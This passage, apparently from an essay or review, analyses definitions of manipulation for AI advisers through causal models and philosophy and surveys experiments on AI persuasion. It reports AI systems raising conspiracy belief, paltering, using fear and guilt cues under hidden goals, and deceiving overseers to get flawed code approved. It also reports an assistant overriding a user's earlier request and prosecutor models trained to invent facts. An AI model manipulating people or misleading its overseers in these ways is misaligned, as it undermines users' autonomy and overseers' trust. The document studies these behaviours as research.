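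*Manipulation in politics and public policy* (2024), by Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea, likewise has one condition about reasons, Suitable Reason, and another about the speaker, Testimonial Honesty. Dowding and Oprea measure the degree of manipulation with a "hypothetical disclosure test", which changes what the listener knows about the speaker, while the reasons test changes the facts the speaker is talking about. Both kinds of test seem useful for expert advice, since a patient can rely on a doctor's advice and lose nothing by learning how the doctor reached it.

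The principal's trust can also be open to manipulation. Gorin describes someone who plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. Until then he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments so that you will believe him, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Each piece of advice passes the reasons test because he would have advised you differently if the facts had been different, but your trust in him fails it because you would have trusted him just as much if he had been staying to deceive you.

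Gorin thinks even the good advice is manipulative. In another of Gorin's examples, a presidential candidate named Green cares only about global warming. She argues persuasively for whichever other policies are popular, wins, and then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin lets us suppose that the popular policies are also the right ones. Voters who would have noticed if her arguments were bad have responded well to reasons, so her arguments pass the test. Gorin still counts her as a manipulator because she cared only about whether the arguments worked.

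On Gorin's definition, an adviser on commission would manipulate the patient even by showing her an accurate test result that favoured B. That definition seems too strict for someone designing an adviser, because the patient would have chosen A if the result had favoured A. Green's voters have a better complaint, because she hid the policy she cared about most. To represent that complaint, a modeller would have to test their votes against all of her plans, not just the policies she argued for.

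### Appeals to feeling and prompts to reflect

Moral persuasion often works through feelings. Someone appealing to the Golden Rule might ask a boy who teases his sister to imagine being teased himself. To test this appeal, suppose the speaker still wants him to stop, but his sister enjoys the teasing. If he imagines her side accurately, he will realise she enjoys it and carry on, so the appeal passes. An appeal that made him feel equally guilty whether or not she enjoyed it would fail.

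The verdict on photographs of diseased lungs depends on what the campaigner could have done if smoking were harmless. Honest photographs of smokers' lungs would then show nothing alarming. But a campaigner who still wanted people to quit could look for the few smokers who had lung disease for some other reason, and those photographs would be just as frightening. As with the doctor, we need to know which standards of honesty to hold the campaigner to in the imagined case.

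Some moral appeals depend on more than the facts. Stories about pigs may persuade a listener because pigs suffer. An intervention can change how much pigs suffer but not whether their suffering matters, since no value of a physical variable would make it stop mattering.

An adviser could also leave the facts alone and ask the patient what she wants from the next five years. Suppose she thinks it over, realises she cares most about travelling, and picks B because it needs fewer hospital visits. If she had cared most about avoiding pain, and A were less painful, the same question would have led her to A. The question passes the test because her choice depends on her own priorities, which are the reasons here. Asking "How would you feel if A made you miss your daughter's wedding?" might lead her to B whatever she cared about most, and it would then fail the test.

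This assumes that she had priorities before the adviser asked. If thinking about the question gave her a preference for travel, she had no earlier preference for an intervention to change.

### Values that no fact settles

Suppose A would give the patient four more years of life than B, but B would leave her more comfortable. At first she would give up to three years for that comfort, so she prefers A. An adviser then praises comfort to her every day for a year, until she would give up to five years for it, and she picks B.

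The principal still responds to the facts about both treatments. She would take A if B were no more comfortable, or if A offered eight more years instead of four. The adviser therefore passes the test for every fact that a modeller could change, although it has altered how much she wants a long life. To fail the adviser, the modeller would need a fact that made it right to give up three years for comfort but a mistake to give up five.

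In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's book, Gorin admits that standards for desires are hard to specify, partly because of the doubt, associated with David Hume, that reason can tell us what to want. A desire might be faulty because it conflicts with what the person thinks she has good reason to do, but that standard doesn't fault the patient's desire for comfort, since after a year of appeals she thinks she has good reason to choose it.

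### Which reasons count

The test uses a variable for which treatment suits her, and the example simply supplies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we cannot evaluate a definition based on tracking reasons until we know which kind of reason it means, such as objective, subjective or moral reasons.

In an example from Gorin, Jacques believes that God gives life its meaning and that he would have no reason to live if life had no meaning. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, shows him the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them through, accepts them and kills himself. He would have rejected weak arguments, so he responds to reasons as he sees them. But he is mistaken about what makes life worth living, and once persuaded he would have killed himself however much he really had to live for. James therefore passes if the test uses Jacques's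 subjective reasons and fails if it uses objective ones.

Subjective reasons are easier to model because researchers can ask people what they believe and value. But a test based on them would not count it as manipulation when an adviser finds a person's false belief and builds a logical argument on it. A test based on objective reasons would, but its designer would have to know what is good for each person, and could use the test to call any choice they dislike a product of manipulation.

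Moral reasons complicate matters further. In another of Gorin's cases, Ms Jackson, who is ninety and unlikely to live more than six months, wants a scarce treatment. Her doctor thinks it should go to a patient who would benefit for longer, and has already decided not to give it to her. To spare her feelings, he tells her that 10% of patients die instead of saying that 90% survive, and she "refuses" it. She would have refused even if there had been plenty for everyone, so her refusal responds neither to the moral reason for giving the treatment to someone else nor to her own wish for it.

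Suppose the doctor had instead made her feel guilty about the other patient, and that this would have worked only because the treatment really was scarce. Her refusal would then depend on what she morally ought to do, if the doctor is right, but not on what is best for her health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what she prefers to do is seriously immoral. The causal model is the same for both kinds of reason, and only our choice of S changes the verdict.

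### Whether the idea assumes an uncaused will

Byrnes doubts that the everyday idea of manipulation would survive a good understanding of how people work, even if everyone agreed on which reasons count. In the same 2026 post where Byrnes rejects advisers that don't care what their listeners conclude, Byrnes also proposes an explanation of why manipulation is so hard to define.

Byrnes thinks people picture a person's will as something that causes actions but has no causes of its own. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will and say Bob manipulated him. We trace the action only as far as Ahmed if he presses the button for his own purposes. But those purposes have causes too, including his upbringing, his surroundings and the hormones that make him hungry.

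The better an observer can predict Ahmed, the less sense it makes to end the explanation of his choice at his will. Byrnes expects a very capable AI to see a person much as we see a pile of rocks we are trying to balance. It could predict how each possible remark would change what the person wants, and would have no use for the idea of leaving the choice to them. A wish to avoid manipulating people would then do little to restrain it. Byrnes notes that people who are good at influencing others already tend to call this inspiration or leadership.

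A mistaken picture of the world can be harmless. The moon seems to follow us as we walk, and an engineer who plans flights to the moon sees this too, but calculates with a better model. Byrnes thinks the comparison is bad news for AI safety, because a capable AI would also plan with its better model of people, and the concept of manipulation belongs to the worse one.

### The compatibilist reply

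*Compatibilists* think that people can choose freely, and be responsible for what they do, even if every choice has earlier causes. In their view, freedom and responsibility depend on the kind of process that produced the choice. Fischer and Ravizza's account is compatibilist because a mechanism can respond to reasons and still be entirely predictable.

The reasons test does not require an uncaused will either. An AI that could predict the patient perfectly would know that both the test result and the stories would lead her to B. It would also know that she would have chosen A if the result had favoured A, and that the stories would have led her to B regardless. A better model of her makes this difference easier to calculate, so the distinction does not disappear in the way Byrnes describes.

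Byrnes could accept this and still doubt that the test captures what people mean by manipulation. One commenter argued that wanting something can be defined without anything mysterious, just as a thermostat's control of temperature can. Byrnes answered that a precise concept may share many features with an everyday one without being the same, and that it is pointless to argue over which is the real one. Even if an AI could calculate the difference, it would still need a motive to prefer influence that responds to reasons, and Byrnes's main concern is how to give it one.

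### Manipulation arguments about free will

Some philosophers argue against compatibilism using cases in which manipulation reprograms most or all of a person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *global manipulation* and says that few people have explored how it relates to ordinary manipulation.

Derk Pereboom's argument has four cases. In each, a man called Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons and meets the usual compatibilist conditions, including responding to reasons.

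1. Neuroscientists control his reasoning directly as he makes the decision.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
3. His family and community trained him to reason that way.
4. He grew up normally, in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

Most people would say that Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists control his reasoning. Pereboom sees no morally relevant difference between each case and the next, from this one to the ordinary deterministic world, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible there either. If he is right, responding to reasons is not enough for responsibility.

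Buckareff (2025) replies that when neuroscientists control Plum directly, their intentions interrupt the causal route from his reasons to his decision, so the decision is not properly his own intentional act. Natural causes don't interrupt that route, and Buckareff concludes from this difference that the argument does not undermine compatibilism.

Alfred Mele describes cases that challenge the reasons test, in which someone changes a person's values and then doesn't interfere again. In one that Gorin retells, a dean who wants an academic called Beth to work harder has psychologists brainwash her overnight. They remove the values that held her back and give her new ones. Afterwards she may respond to reasons very well. She would drop an experiment if it failed and switch to another project if it were more promising. Her decision to work late passes the test, although the dean has plainly manipulated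 her.

One solution is to apply the test to the brainwashing as well as to her later decisions. The brainwashing fails because it would have made her industrious whether or not she had any reason to be. Fischer and Ravizza deal with such cases by requiring that the mechanism behind an action be the person's own, which depends partly on how she came to have it.

But much of a normal upbringing would fail this test too. Parents who teach a small child to be kind could often have taught the same child to be cruel, using the same praise and disapproval. The child doesn't yet have many values with which to judge the lesson. We could excuse the parents because kindness is good, but then we would be relying on our view of kindness and not on how the child learned it.

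Another response is that the presence of a manipulator makes the difference. De Marco and Cyr examine this idea in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, using two more of Mele's characters. Chuck grew into a man who enjoys killing, while brainwashers gave gentle Sally similar values overnight. Many people hold Chuck responsible for his murder but not Sally for hers. The usual objection is that Sally would seem no more responsible if a natural force, such as a freak electrical storm, had changed her brain in the same way.

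Whether someone has been manipulated, unlike whether she is responsible, depends on the manipulator. Suppose a fever, rather than an adviser, makes the patient terrified of A. Her choice of B is as insensitive to the facts as it was after the horror stories, but nobody has manipulated her. The test detects a fault in how she chose, so a definition of manipulation has to add a condition about the fault's source, such as Gorin's requirement that the influence be deliberate or Klenk's that the influencer be indifferent to revealing reasons.

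## Consent, later approval and idealised reflection

Gorin's and Klenk's conditions on the influencer do not depend on whether the principal asked for the influence. Suppose the patient knows she is stubborn and, before the test, tells the adviser to frighten her into taking B if B turns out to suit her. The adviser later does so with the horror stories. The stories exaggerate the danger of A as much as before, and she chooses out of the same fear, but it is much harder to say that the adviser has wronged her.

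On this view, influence is legitimate when the principal authorises it, whatever form it takes. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, John Christman (1991) argues that for any process said to destroy autonomy, he can imagine someone who would autonomously want her choices formed that way. If he is right, no list of forbidden tactics suits everyone. The view also explains why Bob's recommender and Diana's trainer can have the same mathematics but deserve different verdicts, since Diana may have agreed to the nudges and Bob never asked for conspiracy theories.

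### Asking to be changed

A student who asks for mathematics lessons cannot know which theorems she will come to believe, so she consents to a method and not to its results. Consent is harder to interpret when the person later changes her mind. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food.

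If the assistant refuses, it lets the earlier Alice overrule the present one. If it obeys, her first request was pointless, because she made it for this situation. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes the same puzzle for someone deciding whether to become a parent. She may expect a child to change her values, and it is unclear whether she should decide by her current values or her later ones.

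A structural model can at least show whether the assistant caused Alice's reversal. Let W be 1 if she withdraws her first request and 0 if she doesn't, and let $W_h$ be the value W would have taken if the assistant had encouraged her to eat well, as she asked. If W is 1 and $W_h$ is 0, she withdrew the request because of something else the assistant did. It may have spent weeks soothing her worries about her health, or it may have passed on a letter from her doctor saying the diagnosis was wrong. The counterfactual is the same in both cases, so someone still has to judge whether the assistant changed her mind legitimately.

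Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to removing a recommender's incentive to change users' preferences, or penalising it for changing them, because users welcome some changes. One author, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. They write that causal analysis alone "won't cut it" for telling welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

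A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone might like a film but wish she didn't. People also care how their preferences change, and might be happy to acquire a taste for mushrooms through cooking but not through hypnosis. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish. If Alice still wishes she didn't want fast food, the assistant has a reason to hold her to her first request. But if her meta-preference has changed too, the same puzzle applies to it.

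One proposal is for a recommender to predict how an item would change a user and ask her permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers what a film contains. In a model, let c(k, v, v′) be 1 if she permits method k to change her values from v to v′, and 0 otherwise. The model can predict v′ for each method, but c has to come from the user.

The patient's permission also has to be specific enough. If the adviser explains that its horror stories are unrepresentative before asking to tell them, she may discount them, and they will no longer work. She could instead let the adviser do whatever helps her choose well, but somebody would then have to decide whether this covers frightening her.

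### Being glad afterwards

Carroll and colleagues also give Alice's story a different ending. Her assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her health worries satisfied her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her first request and supports her unhealthy habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

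Her approval is an effect of the influence:

message → values → approval

If a manipulator makes someone value the result, she will also approve of it, and the more thoroughly he changes her values, the less likely she is to complain. An adviser rewarded for later approval therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the values that produce that approval. Its objective is final reward, which Carroll and colleagues call a "carte blanche" for influence incentives.

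Later approval still has some value as evidence, because the later self may know things the earlier one could not. For example, a child whose parents make her practise the piano only later learns what it is like to play well. But it is hard to separate what she has learned from how her parents' influence changed her standards.

### Learning how it happened

Christman answers by considering what the person would think if she knew how she had changed. His later essay *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* describes a woman who discovers that she is devoted to revolutionary activities only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, she is not autonomous with respect to it.

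Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the original version of this condition. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

1. She did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

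In the later essay, she must not feel deeply alienated from the desire in light of its history. Someone alienated from a desire feels constricted by it and wants to repudiate it. She can criticise the process and still accept its result, as when someone thinks her upbringing was too restrictive but does not reject the character it gave her.

In a structural model, let H be 1 if a person knows how she acquired a desire or emotion, and let N be 1 if she is alienated from it. Christman's condition requires $N_{H=1} = 0$, meaning that she would not be alienated from it if she knew how she acquired it. Strudler's test for hidden influence also changes what the person knows, but it does so during the influence, to see whether the influence would still work. To apply Christman's condition, we change only what she learns after the influence has worked.

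If the frightened patient learned that her adviser had picked the worst cases to scare her, and that B did suit her, she might disown her fear of A and still be glad she took B. She would lack autonomy with respect to the fear, even though she approved of the outcome. If the stories changed only her beliefs, it is less clear that the condition applies, because Christman designed it for preferences and left open whether it covers beliefs.

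Christman's account is more useful when the adviser praises comfort every day for a year, a case that passes the test for responsiveness to reasons. Suppose the patient learns that the adviser did this to get her to choose B. She might reject her new preference for comfort, or she might decide the adviser helped her see what mattered. Two patients with the same history could react differently, and on Christman's account both reactions would count.

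Researchers could estimate N by telling people how they had been influenced and recording their reactions, but reflection can change what they are trying to measure. Christman imagines someone announcing at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her relationship. Even if she is now more committed to it, the news may shake her partner. Similarly, a person who examines her own commitments may weaken them.

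Reflection can also be mistaken. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude, who is still married, tells himself that his love for his cousin Sue is only friendly concern. His jealousy is a better guide to what he wants than his considered opinion is.

### Being able to stop

The researcher Nora Ammann thinks the legitimacy of a change in values depends on how it came about. The new values themselves are difficult to judge because the change also alters the standards the person uses to judge them. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. A penalty on every change would fail the second requirement.

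Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz, but a recommender starts supplying a stream of jazz videos, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate, Elsa's largely illegitimate and Finley's somewhere in between.

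Ammann proposes asking how far the person determines the process herself, including whether she can slow, stop or redirect it, and offers this as a starting point, not a complete account. Part of the criterion is easy to write as an intervention. For each time t, we suppose the person tries to stop at t, then check whether her values keep changing. This test doesn't require deciding whether jazz is worth loving. Daniel could stop going to concerts, while the cult would probably keep working on Elsa.

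Finley could close the app at any time, but the videos may have made Finley less inclined to. To count this against the recommender, a modeller would need to know how readily Finley should want to stop. The intervention also does not distinguish between the patient's two advisers, since each changes her mind with a single message and she can't forget the test result any more easily than the stories.

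Christman does not require people to be able to give up their values in order to be autonomous. According to a review of his later book, *The Politics of Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks requiring this would be unrealistic because some people's commitments define them so completely. A woman who could not abandon her religion may still be autonomous if sustained reflection would not alienate her from it.

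A commenter on Ammann's proposal thought that some changes would be acceptable even if the person could not stop halfway, just as it may be safer to keep crossing a hanging bridge than to stop partway. For example, someone might ask a clinic to keep her in until she had overcome an addiction. Ammann saw the appeal of this but preferred the stricter rule despite its drawbacks. That rule would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people had a way to back out.

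### What she would conclude with more time

The commenter defended such changes on the grounds that the person would endorse them both now and after learning more. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) bases its definitions of both terms on a modest version of this idea. A person is in *semi-ideal conditions* for a question or choice if she has been shown all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think, given how difficult the matter is.

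A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse in these conditions. It is manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse. If p is her probability for some claim and q is the probability she would endorse, message m is deceptive when

$$|p_m - q| > |p_{silence} - q|$$

This has the same form as the inequality for Noggle's account, with her own better-informed view in place of the adviser's standard. Tarsney wants a definition that does not depend on an AI system's beliefs or intentions, because these are hard to establish.

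The better-informed self advises the actual self, and her advice can differ from what she would do herself. For example, she would not order another test, because she already has all the information, but she might tell her less-informed self to order one.

Semi-ideal conditions also require only that the person see the information, and she may still misunderstand it or reason badly. Tarsney fears that if the standard were perfect reasoning, developers would promote their own opinions. An AI might then hide evidence of side effects so that people kept believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. But under the lower standard, if someone read everything available and still drew the wrong conclusion, a new and better argument that led her to the truth would count as deceptive.

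Tarsney defines available information as what is available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. This would exclude the patient's private test result, so her semi-ideal probability for A would be 0.6. The informing adviser would then count as deceiving her by showing her the result and, because this leads her to choose B, as manipulating her too. The obvious fix for this problem is to include everything the adviser knows.

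After this repair, q is 0 when B suits her. The test result takes her from 0.6 to 0 and the stories take her to 0.45, so both move her closer to 0 and lead her to choose B, as she would endorse. Under Tarsney's definition, neither adviser manipulates her, though the frightening one deceives her about how dangerous A is. Tarsney deliberately defines manipulation by where influence leads rather than how it works, because trustworthy testimony can also bypass deliberation and lead people to wise choices. The definition counts the commissioned adviser as manipulative, because that adviser steers her towards B even when A suits her, but it doesn't count frightening her into the right choice as manipulation.

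A structural model can represent the value of q as a counterfactual by setting her information and thinking time to new values. Someone outside the model has to decide which information is relevant, how much time is enough and how to word the information, since the surgeon's phrasing could still sway a patient who had seen all the statistics.

### When reflection has no single result

Some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed much stronger idealisations. Roderick Firth's ideal observer is omniscient, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues think nobody could reach such a state to give feedback from it, and they doubt that each person has one true set of preferences. Ammann similarly doubts that there is a single idealised self.

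Even modest reflection may lead to different conclusions depending on the order in which someone receives information. Suppose the patient must weigh four extra years of life against comfort. If she first meets people who regret years of painful treatment, and then people who are grateful for the extra time, she might choose comfort. The opposite order might lead her to choose a longer life. Let $q_o$ be her conclusion after receiving the information in order $o$. When $q_o$ varies with $o$, an adviser could choose the order that leads to the conclusion it wants, and she would still endorse the result after full information and ample time.

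A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests combining the results of many possible paths. A designer might, for instance, accept only messages that move the patient closer to the result that most paths reach. But the commenter adds that a person's values determine which paths should count, so the designer would need to know something about the patient's values before combining the results. The difficulty is smaller for factual questions. In the original example, every order that includes the test result leads a competent patient to B.

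Measuring where reflection leads also takes a lot of work. Tarsney describes an experiment that would compare people's beliefs and choices before an AI system's message, after it, and under the best available approximation to semi-ideal conditions. Evaluating one system would take thousands of hours of human work, and developers can easily produce many variants of it. Tarsney therefore suggests training separate AI systems to detect misleading statements and add context, and rewarding them when their effects on people match the observed results of sustained inquiry. Developers might then need to run the experiments only once for each generation of systems.

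An adviser trained against such a detector might still learn to exploit its mistakes. Byrnes thinks the comparison with ideal reflection is worth considering but would be as hard to train into a brain-like AI as Harms's goal of protecting ultimate values.

### When the consent is manipulated

Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is far less agreement about which influences are manipulative. This is a problem for any test on which consent makes influence legitimate, because the consent may itself have been obtained by manipulation. Suppose the adviser tells the patient that people who choose gentle advice usually regret it, then asks permission to be blunt. She agrees, and it tells her the horror stories.

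Her permission counts only if the adviser's opening remark did not manipulate her. Under the consent test, that depends on whether she consented to the remark, and then on whether anyone manipulated that consent. The chain either never ends or ends with an influence she never consented to, such as her upbringing. We seem to need an independent account of manipulation to stop it. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a practical version of this problem, in which a recommender first changes a user's meta-preferences and then changes her preferences with her permission.

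Christman tries to stop the regress by excluding reflection under circumstances that guarantee its result. His examples include drugs that prevent concentration, torture, and an education that severely limits a person's opportunities to ask questions. To apply this condition, we need to know what disables reflection, but we don't need a complete theory of manipulation. It is fairly easy to recognise that drugs and torture disable reflection, but harder to tell whether the adviser's remark about gentle advice does. Christman also admits that the condition needs refining, because everyone's self-reflection is distorted to some degree.

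Christman also lets people examine their traits one at a time, relying on the rest of their values. This helps if only some of those values came from manipulation. But in criticising a rival theory, he points out that brainwashers could give someone a coherent set of desires for her whole life. She might then approve of each desire by the standards of the others.

A designer can avoid much of the regress by asking only whether this adviser manipulated the principal's consent. If no directed path runs from the adviser's decisions to her consent, the adviser did not manipulate it, however we define manipulation. For example, Alice could record her request before she first uses the assistant. The assistant then did not manipulate her into making it, although her friends might have. Unlike Christman's list, this condition requires no judgement about which influences distort reflection.

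Consent of this kind can go out of date, since Alice may recover from her illness. But any new request she makes after a year with the assistant could reflect its influence. Someone else could ask her again after she takes a break from using it, which would remove any immediate pressure but not the effects of the year.

Another approach is to remove the adviser's reason to influence her answer. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies agents that learn their values and might manipulate the process that selects those values. It finds that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but notes that no general agents with the required features were yet known.

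In Alice's case, a designer could try to give the assistant the same expected score whether she keeps her request or withdraws it. The assistant would then gain nothing by steering her decision. But, as with a path-specific objective, it would have no reason to correct a misunderstanding, and the side effects of its actions could still change her mind.

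## How experiments and law draw the line

Researchers can establish whether an adviser changed someone's mind more easily than whether that person consented to the change. They can randomly assign people to talk to the adviser or not, then compare what the two groups believe and do afterwards. AI developers have started to test their models for manipulation this way, and the European Union has banned some manipulative AI systems. Both need to distinguish manipulation from other influence, and they can't do that by measuring the size of an effect.

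### What a randomised experiment measures

Let Y be a belief or a choice and m a message. The experiment estimates the average effect of m:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(m)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(\text{silence})]$$

Random assignment works as an intervention because chance decides who receives the message, so nothing about the people themselves can explain the difference.

Suppose a clinic runs such an experiment on patients who all need treatment B. Patients who hear nothing all choose A. Those who see their test result all choose B, as do those who hear the horror stories. Each message raises the share choosing B from 0 to 100%, so the clinic cannot tell from these figures which message was manipulative.

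Experiments on conspiracy theories have produced nearly this result with real people. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) found that talking to a language model made conspiracy believers less convinced, which challenged the common view that facts cannot move them because they want to believe. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, then tested whether a model could also increase belief. Across three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly instructed the model to argue for or against the theory.

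In the first experiment, which used GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.7 points. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, and the standard version of the model gave similar results.

Participants' impressions also did not reveal which model was misleading them. They rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments for. But the misled participants could still respond to evidence. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, their belief in the conspiracies fell to about 6 points below its starting level.

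### Persuasive power and accuracy

An obvious way to sort these conversations is to check whether the model's claims are true. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

Of eight strategies for making a model persuasive, telling it to focus on facts and evidence worked best. This moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

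The most persuasive methods tended to make the models less accurate, even though giving people information looks like rational persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies.

The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, they found no sign that inaccurate claims helped after controlling for the total number of claims. They therefore lean towards treating inaccuracy as a by-product of packing in more information.

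The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so someone who received 25 claims in that time would have about 20 seconds for each, including the time she spent writing replies. Even accurate claims might not amount to rational persuasion at this pace, since the listener has to be able to assess them.

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Under this instruction, the model raised belief in conspiracies by just 4.8 points when it argued for them, but still lowered belief by 11.2 points when it argued against them. The model sometimes stopped arguing for the conspiracy once it began presenting facts, but its effect also shrank in conversations where it continued. These results are compatible with those on political issues if most political questions have plenty of true material on both sides and most conspiracy theories have much less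 in their favour.

An automated fact-checker rated the claims on both sides of this third experiment as about 90 out of 100 for accuracy, on average. Some of the remaining increase in belief therefore probably came from *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead. The frightening adviser also palters, and checking each of its stories would not reveal this.

### Measuring method and effect separately

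Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation itself, which they define by its interference with reasoning. They build on a 2024 framework by El-Sayed and colleagues that covers harm in the process as well as the outcome. On this view, an attempt to manipulate someone can wrong her even if it fails. Looking at the process is also practical for developers, because before releasing a model they can observe what it writes more reliably than they can predict the effects.

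The team therefore measured two things. A model's *propensity* is how often its responses contain manipulative cues, and its *efficacy* is how much it changes what people believe or do. The list of cues, drawn from the 2024 framework, has eight entries:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making someone doubt her surroundings
- making someone doubt her own perception
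- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Nine studies tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. When the supplements were for sleep, one worked quickly but could leave people groggy, while the other worked more slowly but had a lower risk of side effects.

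About a third of participants read cards that favoured one option. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. In the *explicit* condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues. In the *non-explicit* condition, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment for a trial of their chosen supplement. The researchers later explained that the petition and the trial were not real.

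A language model graded the policy conversations for cues and found at least one in 30.3% of responses in the explicit condition and in 8.8% in the non-explicit condition, where nobody had asked for them.

More cues did not reliably make the model more effective. In the policy studies, both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In finance, the explicit version was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but not at reversing them. In health, the explicit version reversed more views than the non-explicit version or the cards. The non-explicit version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views.

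The team also looked at individual cues. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. These correlations don't show that fear appeals backfire, because the model may have used them mainly on people who were already resisting. The team also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

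The comparison between the two conditions is better evidence, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. In the policy studies, the explicit instruction more than tripled the rate of cues but did not detectably increase persuasion. However, the instruction could have changed other things about the conversations, such as how many facts the model offered.

Akbulut and colleagues call their second measure *persuasive* efficacy because ordinary arguments may have changed people's minds. Neither measure shows how much of the change manipulation caused. To measure that, researchers would need to vary a cue while keeping the rest of the message the same. This is hard even to imagine with the frightening adviser, since little would remain of its stories without the fear.

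### Lists that disagree

A count of cues is only as reliable as the list it uses, and researchers' lists conflict. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, which trained language models to act as prosecutors in Old Bailey trials, lists 42 strategies and classifies 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned ones are either distortive, such as misrepresenting evidence, or coercive, such as threats.

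| Technique | Akbulut and colleagues | *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear or guilt | Manipulative | Aligned |
| Urgency or scarcity | Manipulative if false | Aligned |
| Pointing out what most people do | Manipulative if it pressures someone to conform | Aligned, unless it forces someone to conform |
| False promises | Manipulative | Misaligned |
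| Inventing evidence | Not among the eight cues | Misaligned |
| Telling the listener what to decide | Not among the eight cues | Misaligned |

The first list would flag the horror stories as an appeal to fear. The second would probably pass them, since it allows negative emotions and storytelling, and the stories do not misreport anything. But the second list would flag an honest doctor who tells the patient to choose B, because it counts asserting what someone ought to decide as "belief coercion", though patients often want that from a doctor.

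Part of the disagreement comes from the different settings. A prosecutor who tells jurors exactly how probable guilt is may be overstepping in a way that a doctor giving a recommendation is not. A list that works in one setting therefore has to be reassessed before anyone uses it in another.

A third approach treats manipulation as one technique of persuasion, alongside appeals to authority. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that try to influence other AI agents, for example to get flawed code approved. It distinguishes persuasion, deception and coercion by how each affects the target's decision. Persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings, deception supplies false information, and coercion threatens or imposes penalties. Under this scheme, both of the patient's advisers persuade her, since neither lies about the treatments or threatens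 her.

These categories are easier to apply than a definition of manipulation, but the agents did not keep to them. The researchers forbade agents in the persuasion condition to make things up, yet 57% of the conversations in which they sought an overseer's approval contained a false claim.

### Training against a list

A list can still be useful in training even if people disagree about some entries. When the Old Bailey prosecutors were rewarded only for changing a sceptical juror's belief, the smaller of the two main models raised the probability of conviction by 0.86 per game, up from 0.49. The models also used over 25% more misaligned strategies per game. Their tendency to invent facts carried over to two tasks they had not trained on, selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

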